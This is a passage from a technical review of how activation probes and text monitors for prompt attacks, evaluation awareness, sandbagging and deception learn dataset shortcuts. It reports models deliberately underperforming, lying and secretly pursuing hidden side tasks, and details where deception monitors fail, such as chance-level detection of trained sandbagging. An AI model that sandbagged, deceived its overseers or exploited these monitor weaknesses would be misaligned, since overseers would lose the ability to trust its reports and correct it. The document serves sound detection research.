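| Class balancing | Gives malicious and benign prompts the same weight | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma) | Removes the 22 features with low retention | +0.7 |

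Reweighting was unlikely to work for the eleven datasets with only one label, because every LLMail prompt is malicious whatever its weight. Projection may delete some of the harm signal along with the directions that identify datasets, because a classifier can use harm to tell AdvBench from a set of everyday instructions. After the projection, recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing.

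A developer could break the link between format and label by adding harmless data in the same format. For Mosscap, this could be harmless questions that follow the same system prompt, and for LLMail, harmless emails with the same field labels. The probe would then need some other way to tell the prompts apart.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

How well a probe transfers also depends on which token's activations it reads. In Fomin's results, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%.

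In October 2026, David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message, read the activations at the instruction's last token, and removed the instruction before the model answered. They trained the probes on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
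|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no meaning, so the gain in ranking on Llama and Gemma comes from asking for a classification, not from words such as "malicious". Meaningful labels mattered more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate on Llama, they raised average recall by 19.6 points, while A and B lowered it by 8.4 points.

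The added text may help by making different datasets look more alike. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin computed the direction from the average benign activation to the average malicious one. On Gemma, these directions were nearly perpendicular without added text, with an average cosine of 0.18. With an instruction to classify, the average cosine was 0.90. A direction computed from the other sources separated a left-out source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without added text. But any added text raised the AUROC to about 0.93, so the similarity between directions can't fully explain why adding an instruction to classify works better than adding a fact about the ocean.

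David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between random splits and left-out datasets, or to have shown that the probe detects harm itself. The averages also combine very different results. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully lowered the AUROC for Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63 but raised it for several other datasets.

### Format in probes for evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, with probes that separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from user chats. Benchmark questions often have lettered options or a fixed layout, which chat messages rarely have, so the format alone is almost enough to predict the label.

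In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated context from format with a 2×2 design, in which each context appears in each format. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled each kind of prompt as a test. The standard probe was trained on only the first and third rows, and the crossed probe on all four.

| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
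|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Casual | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Casual | First messages from ShareGPT chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Such a table shows the effects of format and context separately. Changing only the format shifts the standard probe's rate by 98.8 points for tests and 94.5 for ordinary use, an average of about 97. Changing only the context shifts it by 4.3 points in the benchmark format and not at all in the casual one, an average of about 2. For the crossed probe, the averages are about 3 points for format and 96 for context.

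Devbunova ruled out length and academic tone as explanations. The chat messages were as long as the benchmark questions, and nearly all of them were still labelled as ordinary use after being rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that did the rewriting, sometimes answered the multiple-choice questions it wrote. Until these answers were removed, the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, so the answers had been hiding part of the format effect.

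The result for the standard probe is convincing, at least for this one model. The crossed probe's result is harder to interpret, because the source still determines the label in all four rows. Devbunova tested the probe on a random 20% of the same data, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's way of writing questions. MuTual is also only a stand-in for a conversational test, since the first line of a dialogue doesn't test much by itself.

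Another of Devbunova's results supports this doubt. The crossed probe labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are collections of test prompts. Most are plain requests that a malicious user might also send, so a model might not recognise them as tests. But a probe that detects testing in general should probably have flagged at least a few. A better check would leave out one source at a time, for example by replacing MuTual with a different conversational test.

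### Later tests with rewritten prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked language models whether each of Devbunova's prompts came from a test or from ordinary use. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where format and context go together, to 0.508 on the crossed prompts.

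Rewriting the prompts affected their probes much less. On a separate set of questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight, a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of held-out prompts, while Gemma's own accuracy on the rewritten prompts fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the difference between testing and deployment even when its answers don't reflect it.

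This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on exact wording. But rewriting keeps the content of a prompt, so any difference in topic between the test prompts and ordinary prompts remains. The 2×2 data would be a harder test for these probes than paraphrases of their training questions.

Another approach is to control the training data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probes from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Neither prompt looks like a benchmark question, so the probe has little chance to learn benchmark format. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models.

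However, they measured this by comparing real chats from WildChat with questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the source and the label coincide again, this time in the test data. A direction learned from the word "evaluator" might separate the two sources for other reasons, and at several layers the AUROC was below chance. The probe's score also barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. This doesn't rule out that the probe detects when a model recognises a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

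### Detectors that learn who wrote the text

When several models write the examples, a detector can learn which model wrote each one, as happened with preference pairs. Lie detectors have the same problem. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, 2026) studied detectors of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. These detectors were text classifiers, not activation probes, because they classified embeddings of the models' written answers.

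Suppose that model A writes the deceptive answers and model B the honest ones. Both the author and the honesty differ, so a detector could use either. Two other comparisons separate them:

| Comparison | A detector of deception should | A detector of authorship should |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers by A, honest answers by B | Succeed | Succeed |
| Deceptive answers by A, honest answers by A | Succeed | Fail |
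| Honest answers by A, honest answers by B | Fail | Succeed |

The second row is a *same-author control* and the third an *honest-against-honest control*. Lin and colleagues' detectors caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% interval 82% to 94%) when different models wrote the honest and deceptive answers, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the same model wrote both. They were also highly accurate at telling one model's honest answers from another's. All three results match the last column of the table.

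Success on honest-against-honest pairs shows that the authorship cue is strong enough for the detector to use, and failure on same-author pairs shows that the detector doesn't work without it. An AUROC for the same-author pairs would show whether the ranking failed or the detector only needed a different threshold.

Whether an answer is correct can be a cue too. Lin and colleagues examined *trusted monitoring*, in which a model that developers trust rates another model's output for suspicious behaviour. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. A fair test for sandbagging, in which a model gives wrong answers on purpose, should therefore compare deliberate errors with a weak model's honest mistakes.

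Sandbagging may still be detectable in other ways. In a companion paper, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues describe *cross-context consistency*, which compares a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question. They argue that a model lacking an ability is confused in much the same way each time, while a model hiding an ability chooses how to appear weak, and those choices vary more. The method measures how far apart the answers' embeddings are and needs no training data, so it cannot learn to recognise the authors in a training set. It caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate.

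### When the author is visible only in the activations

Activation probes can also identify which model produced the activations. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five language models, an honest one on correct answers and a dishonest one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC above 0.999.

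As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning therefore changes the activations in a way that a probe can detect, whatever the training data contained. This test is the activation version of the honest-against-honest control. Its result means that near-perfect separation of an honest and a dishonest version is no evidence of an honesty signal.

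Zolfaghari argues that the mark left by training is largely separate from honesty, because the direction that separates the two control versions had an average cosine below 0.05 with the direction that separates the honest version from the dishonest one. On Llama-3.1-8B the cosine was 0.038, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in a space of that size. The bigger problem is that each training run can leave its own mark, so the marks on the honest and dishonest versions may differ from those on the control versions. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that the honesty probe is unaffected by the marks on the two versions it separates.

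The other results are hard to reconcile. The probes for four of the five models transferred almost perfectly from TruthfulQA to MMLU questions, as expected if they recognised the model. But on paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59, although a mark left by fine-tuning should survive rewording. A same-author control would avoid this ambiguity by comparing true and false answers from a single version of the model.

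### What a source classifier adds

Partial-input baselines can detect some of these cues, but an auditor may misidentify them. An answer-only classifier would probably do well on Lin and colleagues' mixed-model data, and an auditor might conclude that deceptive answers have a recognisable style. A word-count classifier might flag "Subject" in a harmfulness dataset, and an auditor might delete the word, when the problem is that nearly all the emails are attacks. With the fine-tuned models, a text baseline cannot detect the cue at all if both versions process the same text.

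Partial-input baselines also miss cues outside the part of the input they keep. A classifier given only the user's message can't use Mosscap's system prompt, but a probe on the last token of that message can, because the token's activations depend on everything before it. A baseline that uses only length would have detected little in Devbunova's length-matched data, where format was a nearly perfect cue.

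A *source classifier* tests for the cue directly by predicting where each example came from. To find out how much this could help a probe, the auditor combines its predictions with the make-up of the sources:

source score = Σ_s P(s | x) · (share of source s that is malicious).

Here P(s | x) is the classifier's probability that prompt x came from source s. If the classifier gives a prompt a 70% chance of coming from LLMail, which is all malicious, and a 30% chance of coming from Enron, which is all benign, the prompt's source score is 0.7. The AUROC of these scores is a baseline the probe should beat, like the 0.974 for a classifier that always identifies the dataset correctly.

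This floor can be too strict, because a source classifier may recognise a malicious dataset by its harmful content. The auditor can check this by training the classifier only on sources with the same label. If it can distinguish one collection of everyday instructions from another, harm can't be the reason. The auditor should also run it on the text and on the activations, since traces of fine-tuning appear only in the activations.

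To find out whether a probe depends on the cue, the auditor still has to break the link between source and label, by leaving out datasets, crossing format with context or using a single author. For example, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* cites fake-news research by Schuster and colleagues, in which detectors based on writing style got much worse once an article's origin no longer indicated whether it was true.

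All of these tests require a record of where each example came from, including the model that wrote it, the system prompt and any later rewriting. Developers who merge datasets often keep only the text and the label, and the rest is then difficult to recover.

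## Honesty probes trained on scripted contrast pairs

A researcher who scripts every training example knows where each one came from and can also make the honest and dishonest statements match word for word. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained Apollo Research's deception probe on pairs like this, adapting a design by Zou and colleagues. Both examples in a pair contain the same statement, so a probe can't infer the label from its style, but it can still infer the label from the instruction before the statement.

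### One statement after two instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
2. Write two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one.
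3. Place the statement after each instruction as if it were the model's reply. The model didn't write it, so the text is off-policy.
4. Run both versions through the model and copy out the activations at every token of the statement except the last five.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction came first.

Removing the last five tokens shortens the example to roughly "The blue whale is the". Natarajan and colleagues explain that the cut stops the probe from detecting whether the statement is true. Truth couldn't predict the label anyway, because the same statement appears in both halves. But the cut does remove a subtler cue. A true statement is expected from an honest speaker and surprising from a dishonest one, so how expected the final words are could reveal the label.

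The cut also means that a training example labelled dishonest need not contain a lie, since it contains only an instruction to be dishonest and the start of a sentence that someone else wrote.

### Hiding the statement or the instruction

The partial-input audit of these pairs needs no training run, because the results follow from the design:

| Input to the classifier | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
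| Statement only | 50% |
| Instruction only | 100% |
| Instruction and statement | 100% |

An auditor who trains a statement-only classifier may score far below 50%. Suppose each of 200 statements appears twice, once with each label, and a random fifth of the 400 examples goes into the test set. For about 80% of the test examples, the other copy is in the training set. A classifier that memorises statements gets all of those wrong and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 10%. Keeping both copies of a statement on the same side of the split brings accuracy back to 50%.

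The instruction-only classifier needs just one word, "honest" or "dishonest", which also affects the later activations that the probe reads. A simple version of what the probe learns is the average difference

d = mean over s of [Φ(dishonest, s) − Φ(honest, s)],

where Φ(i, s) is the activation vector for statement s after instruction i. Anything that depends only on the statement cancels. What remains is everything the instruction changed, which could include a trace of the word "dishonest", the topic of deception, a persona and an intention to lie. These always occur together in the training pairs, so adding more statements can't separate them.

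An auditor could have predicted several things from this before anyone trained a probe:

- Rewording the instructions should change the probe a lot, and swapping the statements should change it very little.
- The probe may flag honest text that merely has to do with deception.
- The probe may get worse when nothing in the context gives the behaviour away.

The audit can't show that these risks are real. Instructing a model is the easiest way to make it dishonest, and a probe that detected only the intention to lie would also separate these pairs perfectly.

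### Results on more realistic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in settings very different from the training pairs. A trading bot concealed that it had used an insider tip, a model deliberately failed questions about dangerous knowledge, and a chatbot played characters such as a dishonest car salesman. Across the evaluation datasets, the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. Because these scenarios are worded differently from the training instruction, this is good evidence that the probes detect more than that instruction.

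The corrected recall of 73.2% at a 1% false-positive rate means the probe misses about 268 of every 1,000 deceptive responses, rather than the 10 to 50 implied by the original 95–99%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

The two measures also use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from similar scenarios, while the false-positive rate comes from chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) notes that the probe responds far less to this chat than to the honest responses, and takes this as a sign that it may partly detect text related to deception rather than deception itself, which is the second risk from the audit.

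Suppose a monitor uses a probe whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The mean is 0 for ordinary chat, 2 for honest responses in scenarios about deception, and 5 for deceptive responses. The AUROC for deceptive against honest responses is 0.98, and a threshold with 1% false alarms on chat catches 99.6% of the deceptive responses. But the same threshold also flags 37% of the honest responses in the deception scenarios.

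Some of the probe's errors fit this pattern. For example, it flagged confessions of earlier deception, which are about deception but are honest. Other errors, including one on a plainly honest response, have no obvious explanation.

Apollo Research also compared several other probes:

- A probe trained on role-play, in which a character has an incentive to lie, separated honest from deceptive responses well but couldn't separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat. If all its training examples were role-play, nothing in training determined how it would score anything else.
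- A probe that reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.
- A probe fitted to a single question without context, like MacDiarmid and colleagues' one-pair probe, worked poorly.

GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading only the transcripts, even though the researchers had spent more effort on improving the probes. The probes' high AUROC is therefore no evidence that they detect anything that isn't visible in the text, though they might still be useful as monitors that need less compute.

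### The instruction pair matters more than the statements

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with different instructions, statements, layers and ways of choosing tokens. They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in the probes' scores among these factors, and repeated it on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Factor | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama |
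|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the *intent* to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The claim about content follows from the design, because a probe can't learn anything about content from identical statements. One of their alternative training sets had no statements, and the probes used only the tokens that mark the turns of the conversation.

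The instruction pair would account for most of the variance even if the probes detected only a trace of the instruction's wording, so this result doesn't show that the probes detect honesty. To separate the two explanations, researchers need test data in which models tell the truth despite being instructed to lie, or lie without being instructed to.

The researchers also asked whether a better instruction pair could fix the probe. They had a language model write 57 pairs. Sixteen targeted particular kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, bluffing and forgery. Another seven covered behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and 34 varied the phrasing. They evaluated the resulting probes on ten datasets:

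| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original Apollo instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on held-out validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

Using one better instruction pair for all datasets adds only 0.032, while matching the pair to each dataset adds 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because choosing the best pair requires knowing the labels. It is also slightly inflated by choosing the highest of many noisy scores, since an AUROC near 0.7 on a dataset of about 200 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.04.

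The choice of contrast pair does affect how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

They then tested whether the right pair can be chosen in advance. They built a dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception by prompting the model to engage in it or not. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, where about three would be expected by chance. Some scores were nearly perfect, such as 0.999 for evasion. But prompting the model to be evasive or direct repeats the flaw in the training pairs, because a classifier that reads only the prompt could label every example. These tests therefore show that a probe trained on one instruction to evade recognises another such instruction, but not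 that it recognises evasion.

### Where the original probe fails

Across the ten datasets, the original probe scored highest (0.984) on the Convincing Game, in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie. It scored lowest (0.374) on a part of MASK in which a role pressures the model to misstate something it knows.

In one MASK item, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to promote the company's commitment to safety, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to state the truth or its opposite correctly classified the answer as honest.

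The instruction to leave things out might explain this false alarm, but it can't explain the score of 0.374. If every prompt in the dataset applies similar pressure, a probe that detects only the pressure should score about 0.5, so something else must make the probe rank truthful answers above lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to answers that break the role, since a spokesperson who admits fault isn't doing what the role requires. That would resemble the persona data, where telling the truth also meant disobeying an instruction, and where Cooney and colleagues' probe scored 0.328.

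The best taxonomy pair raised the AUROC on this dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, which accounts for a large part of the average improvement. Reversing the sign of the original probe would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement on this dataset comes from correcting the sign, and the resulting probe is still not very good.

Natarajan and colleagues also found that the original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. According to them, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, which tested Apollo's probes against a monitor that reads the text, found the same problem. It's unclear whether someone auditing the training pairs would have predicted this, because both instructions tell the model to pretend, so pretending doesn't indicate the label. They also cite earlier work by Levy, which suggests that probes of this family separate recalling facts from other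 tasks, such as writing science fiction. All the training statements are short factual claims, so the pairs include no examples of harmless invention.

### Removing the telltale text

A probe that relies on text revealing the target behaviour should perform worse without that text. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, filtering out such text, including system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered probe performance by 8 to 38 AUROC points. Researchers routinely apply this filter when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, so comparing those monitors with unfiltered probes favours the probes.

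The audit gives reason to expect these drops, but they have another possible cause. A system prompt that tells a model to fail a test both reveals the label and causes the failure. If a researcher deletes the prompt and runs the old answer through the model again, the model may no longer represent any intention to fail. Even a perfect probe for that intention would then score lower.

The same study avoids this problem with *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way. These models misbehaved without saying so in their outputs. For sandbagging, the probe's AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered transcripts. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

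Training a model organism also changes its activations in ways unrelated to the behaviour, as Zolfaghari found with control models. These changes may account for part of the gap, but the same problem would arise when monitoring any model that had learned to sandbag during training.

### Transfer between deception datasets

A general deception probe should work on kinds of deception missing from its training data. An independent researcher tested this on the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging transcripts released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. In 30 tests on the other datasets, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, which means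 they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

This doesn't refute the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The small models processed text that the large one had written, and the probes were trained on single scenarios instead of instructed pairs. The datasets also differ in format, since the role-plays are free dialogue and the sandbagging items are multiple-choice questions.

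The sandbagging data also contain a strong source cue. Nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions from WMDP, a benchmark about dangerous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones are to questions from MMLU. A score based only on which benchmark a question came from has an AUROC of 0.946. The small models' probes, trained and tested on this dataset, scored 0.99 to 1.00, which is only slightly higher. The cue matters less for Apollo's probe, which wasn't trained on these questions. Its AUROC could still be inflated if dangerous topics happen to raise its score, so 0.946 is a fairer baseline than 0.5 for that dataset too.

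The same researcher then checked whether the reversed rankings came from the format of the answers. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each sandbagging response was replaced with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. Separate probes used the average over the whole response and over its last four tokens:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
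| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence raised the score by 0.207 with one method and lowered it by 0.192 with the other. Anyone who tried only one method would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the effect of format. But the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so format wasn't the only thing that changed.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variance. The difference may come from the training data. In instructed pairs, every token of the statement follows the same instruction, so the probe's choice of tokens may not matter much. The opening, reasoning and final answer of a free-form response can contain quite different cues.

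Reversed rankings also occur in larger models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 that used models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Afterwards, it tested its probes on 28 deception datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but each of the five linear probes significantly reversed the ranking on at least one unfamiliar dataset. EleutherAI's final entry relied mainly on a second language model that read the transcripts.

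An audit of the training data can reveal a cue whose relation to the label might reverse, but it can't predict where the reversal will happen, because that depends on the new data.

### Is scripted text the problem?

Replacing off-policy text doesn't seem to be enough to make lie detectors generalize, even though such text is a plausible cause of their failures. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models had generated in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the other half, barely better than a model without this fine-tuning.

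These detectors were whole language models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to linear probes, though the pattern is familiar. Training a detector on one task in which a model denied having an ability helped it on another such task, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

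Narrow training data may also cause probes to fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on text in several styles, the probes averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. The activations evidently contained the signal, but the probes had not learned to use it reliably from the original training data.

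The paper also tested whether the probes were only measuring the model's uncertainty. Removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty does not account for the probes' performance. A detector limited to one dimension reached an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while detectors with at least five dimensions recovered the signal. Information about deception therefore seems to be spread over many weak features, and a probe trained on a narrow dataset may learn the wrong combination of them.

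A partial-input baseline would not have predicted the collapse under new styles, because it detects differences between the two classes, and in instructed pairs both classes have the same style. A dataset whose statements are all plain sentences about whales or capitals passes the statement-only test perfectly, so the auditor has to check separately how varied the data are.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tries to choose a better mixture of features without new training data. It breaks the activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. For each component, a language model reads the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and judges whether they suggest a form of deception that would carry over to other data. A new probe then uses only the best-rated components.

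Choosing components this way closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best possible choice of components on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training set. Reading the examples behind each component can therefore reveal cues that a text baseline misses, although the reliability of this check depends on the language model judging the examples.

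### Breaking the link between instruction and label

Researchers can keep the instruction in the data while preventing it from predicting the label. For one of its probes, EleutherAI used only cases where a model was told to lie, and compared those where it lied with those where it stayed honest. An instruction-only classifier scores 50% on such data. EleutherAI used this probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no factual claim its text-reading judge could check.

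Scripts can achieve the same thing. *Telling FIBS* introduces a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, about three quarters of which extend existing datasets with a follow-up question. For example, the script takes a conversation with a known honest or deceptive answer, adds "Did you answer accurately?" and supplies a reply. The label depends on whether this last reply is false:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
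|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Lie |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |
| Deceptive | Yes | Lie |

This is the same XOR pattern as in the British and American spellings, but here it helps the auditor. If the four rows are equally common, neither the first answer nor the last reply alone predicts whether the last reply is a lie. An instruction to lie predicts that the first answer is deceptive, but not whether the last reply is a lie. A classifier has to combine the first answer and the last reply, which is close to the task the researchers want it to learn.

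The dataset also has equal numbers of honest and false examples, controls for length and number of messages, and includes at most 8,000 examples from each of its 28 sources. Some sources contain text that a model itself generated under pressure or in deception games. The researchers added off-policy examples to those sources so that a probe can't use the origin of the text as a shortcut.

They handle the topic of deception at test time. After a transcript, they ask a question such as whether the model did anything the user hadn't requested, and score both possible replies. Suppose that the probe's score is the sum of a general reaction to the context, g(C), and a part that also depends on the reply, f(C, reply). The difference is

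score(C, "No") − score(C, "Yes") = f(C, "No") − f(C, "Yes").

The general reaction cancels, so a context that merely mentions deception no longer raises the score. The cancellation is exact only if the two parts are additive.

The best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting steps in which an AI agent worked on a hidden side task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor given only the agent's actions. More training data improved the results. The agent's transcripts were on-policy, but almost none of the probes' training text came from the models under test. Scripted and borrowed text can evidently produce a probe that transfers.

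The instruction cue is partly present in this test. Agents with a side task were instructed to pursue it, and the activations can carry traces of that instruction, whereas the text monitors didn't receive the system prompt. But the test also counts the steps before an agent started its side task as negatives, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

The improvement over Apollo's probe can't all come from the data, because the best probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and several layers, and the models under test are newer and larger. To measure how much the data contribute, one could train two linear probes of the same design, one on instructed pairs and the other on an equal number of these transcripts, and test both on the same agents.

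## On-policy examples and verified lies

In instructed pairs and most of the follow-up transcripts, the probed model did not write the text in its turn. Researchers *prefill* the turn, meaning they insert words as if the model had written them, and read the activations as the model processes those words. A monitor has to catch lies that a model produces on its own, and the activations for those lies may be different.

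### Words the model would not have chosen

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Peru, and the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.98 and "Santiago" 0.001. The *surprisal* of a word is −log2 of its probability, so "Lima" has a surprisal of 0.03 bits and "Santiago" about 10. After an instruction to lie, the model might give "Santiago" a probability of 0.3, or only 1.7 bits. A probe trained on scripted truths and falsehoods can therefore do well by measuring surprisal, but much of that signal disappears when the model generates the lie itself. To check for this, an auditor can score each example by its average surprisal and compare the resulting AUROC with the probe's.

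Activations can also reveal that the model didn't write the text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a vector that, when applied while the model reads a text, can make it believe or disbelieve that it wrote the text. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), chat models carry an internal signal that prefilled text isn't theirs, though how they use their surprise at the input remains unclear.

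A model may also disagree with the words in its turn. After reading "Santiago", it might intend to correct the mistake rather than to deceive. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, warn that the many safety studies that rely on prefilling may lose validity if models recognise the inserted text and act on it.

Surprise and authorship are artifacts only if they correlate with the label. If all the lies are scripted and the model wrote all the honest answers, authorship predicts dishonesty. In the instructed pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, both halves contain the same scripted statement, so authorship can't predict the label. But the model may never have formed an intention to deceive in those pairs, in which case a probe can't learn to recognise one from them.

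### From scripted statements to trained lies

The table orders data by how much of the lie comes from the probed model.

| Origin of the lie | What else may separate lies from honest answers | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| A script states a falsehood | Surprise or disagreement | The statement is false |
| A script supplies a statement after an instruction to be dishonest | The instruction | The instruction |
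| Another model wrote the lie | That model's style, if it wrote only the lies | The other model's situation |
| The probed model lies because a prompt tells it to | The instruction or the role | The model answers correctly without the instruction |
| The probed model lies under pressure, without an instruction to lie | The pressure | The answer contradicts what the model says in a neutral setting |
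| The probed model lies because of its training | Marks left by fine-tuning, or the topic | The design of the training, or reasoning that shows the model knows better |

Towards the bottom of the table, the text becomes more like what a monitor would face, but the labels become harder to establish. They depend on what the model believes, which can't be looked up the way one can check that Lima isn't in Norway.

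### When synthetic text is enough

For some targets, probes trained entirely on synthetic text transfer well to real data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained to detect conversations where a lot could go wrong, such as those about medical or financial decisions. GPT-4o wrote all roughly 8,000 training messages. It first invented pairs of situations with similar people and topics but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher and students discover a chemical plant illegally dumping waste, while another teacher's class loses interest in composting. It then wrote a message for each situation, with the same tone, language and approximate length.

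The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical reports and social media posts. The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probes. Training on the synthetic messages helped even when 256 such examples were available.

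Vocabulary explains only part of the probe's performance. A word-count classifier labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. But on the outside datasets, even the best classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe. The probe was still too sensitive to some words. It flagged a message about fetching a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

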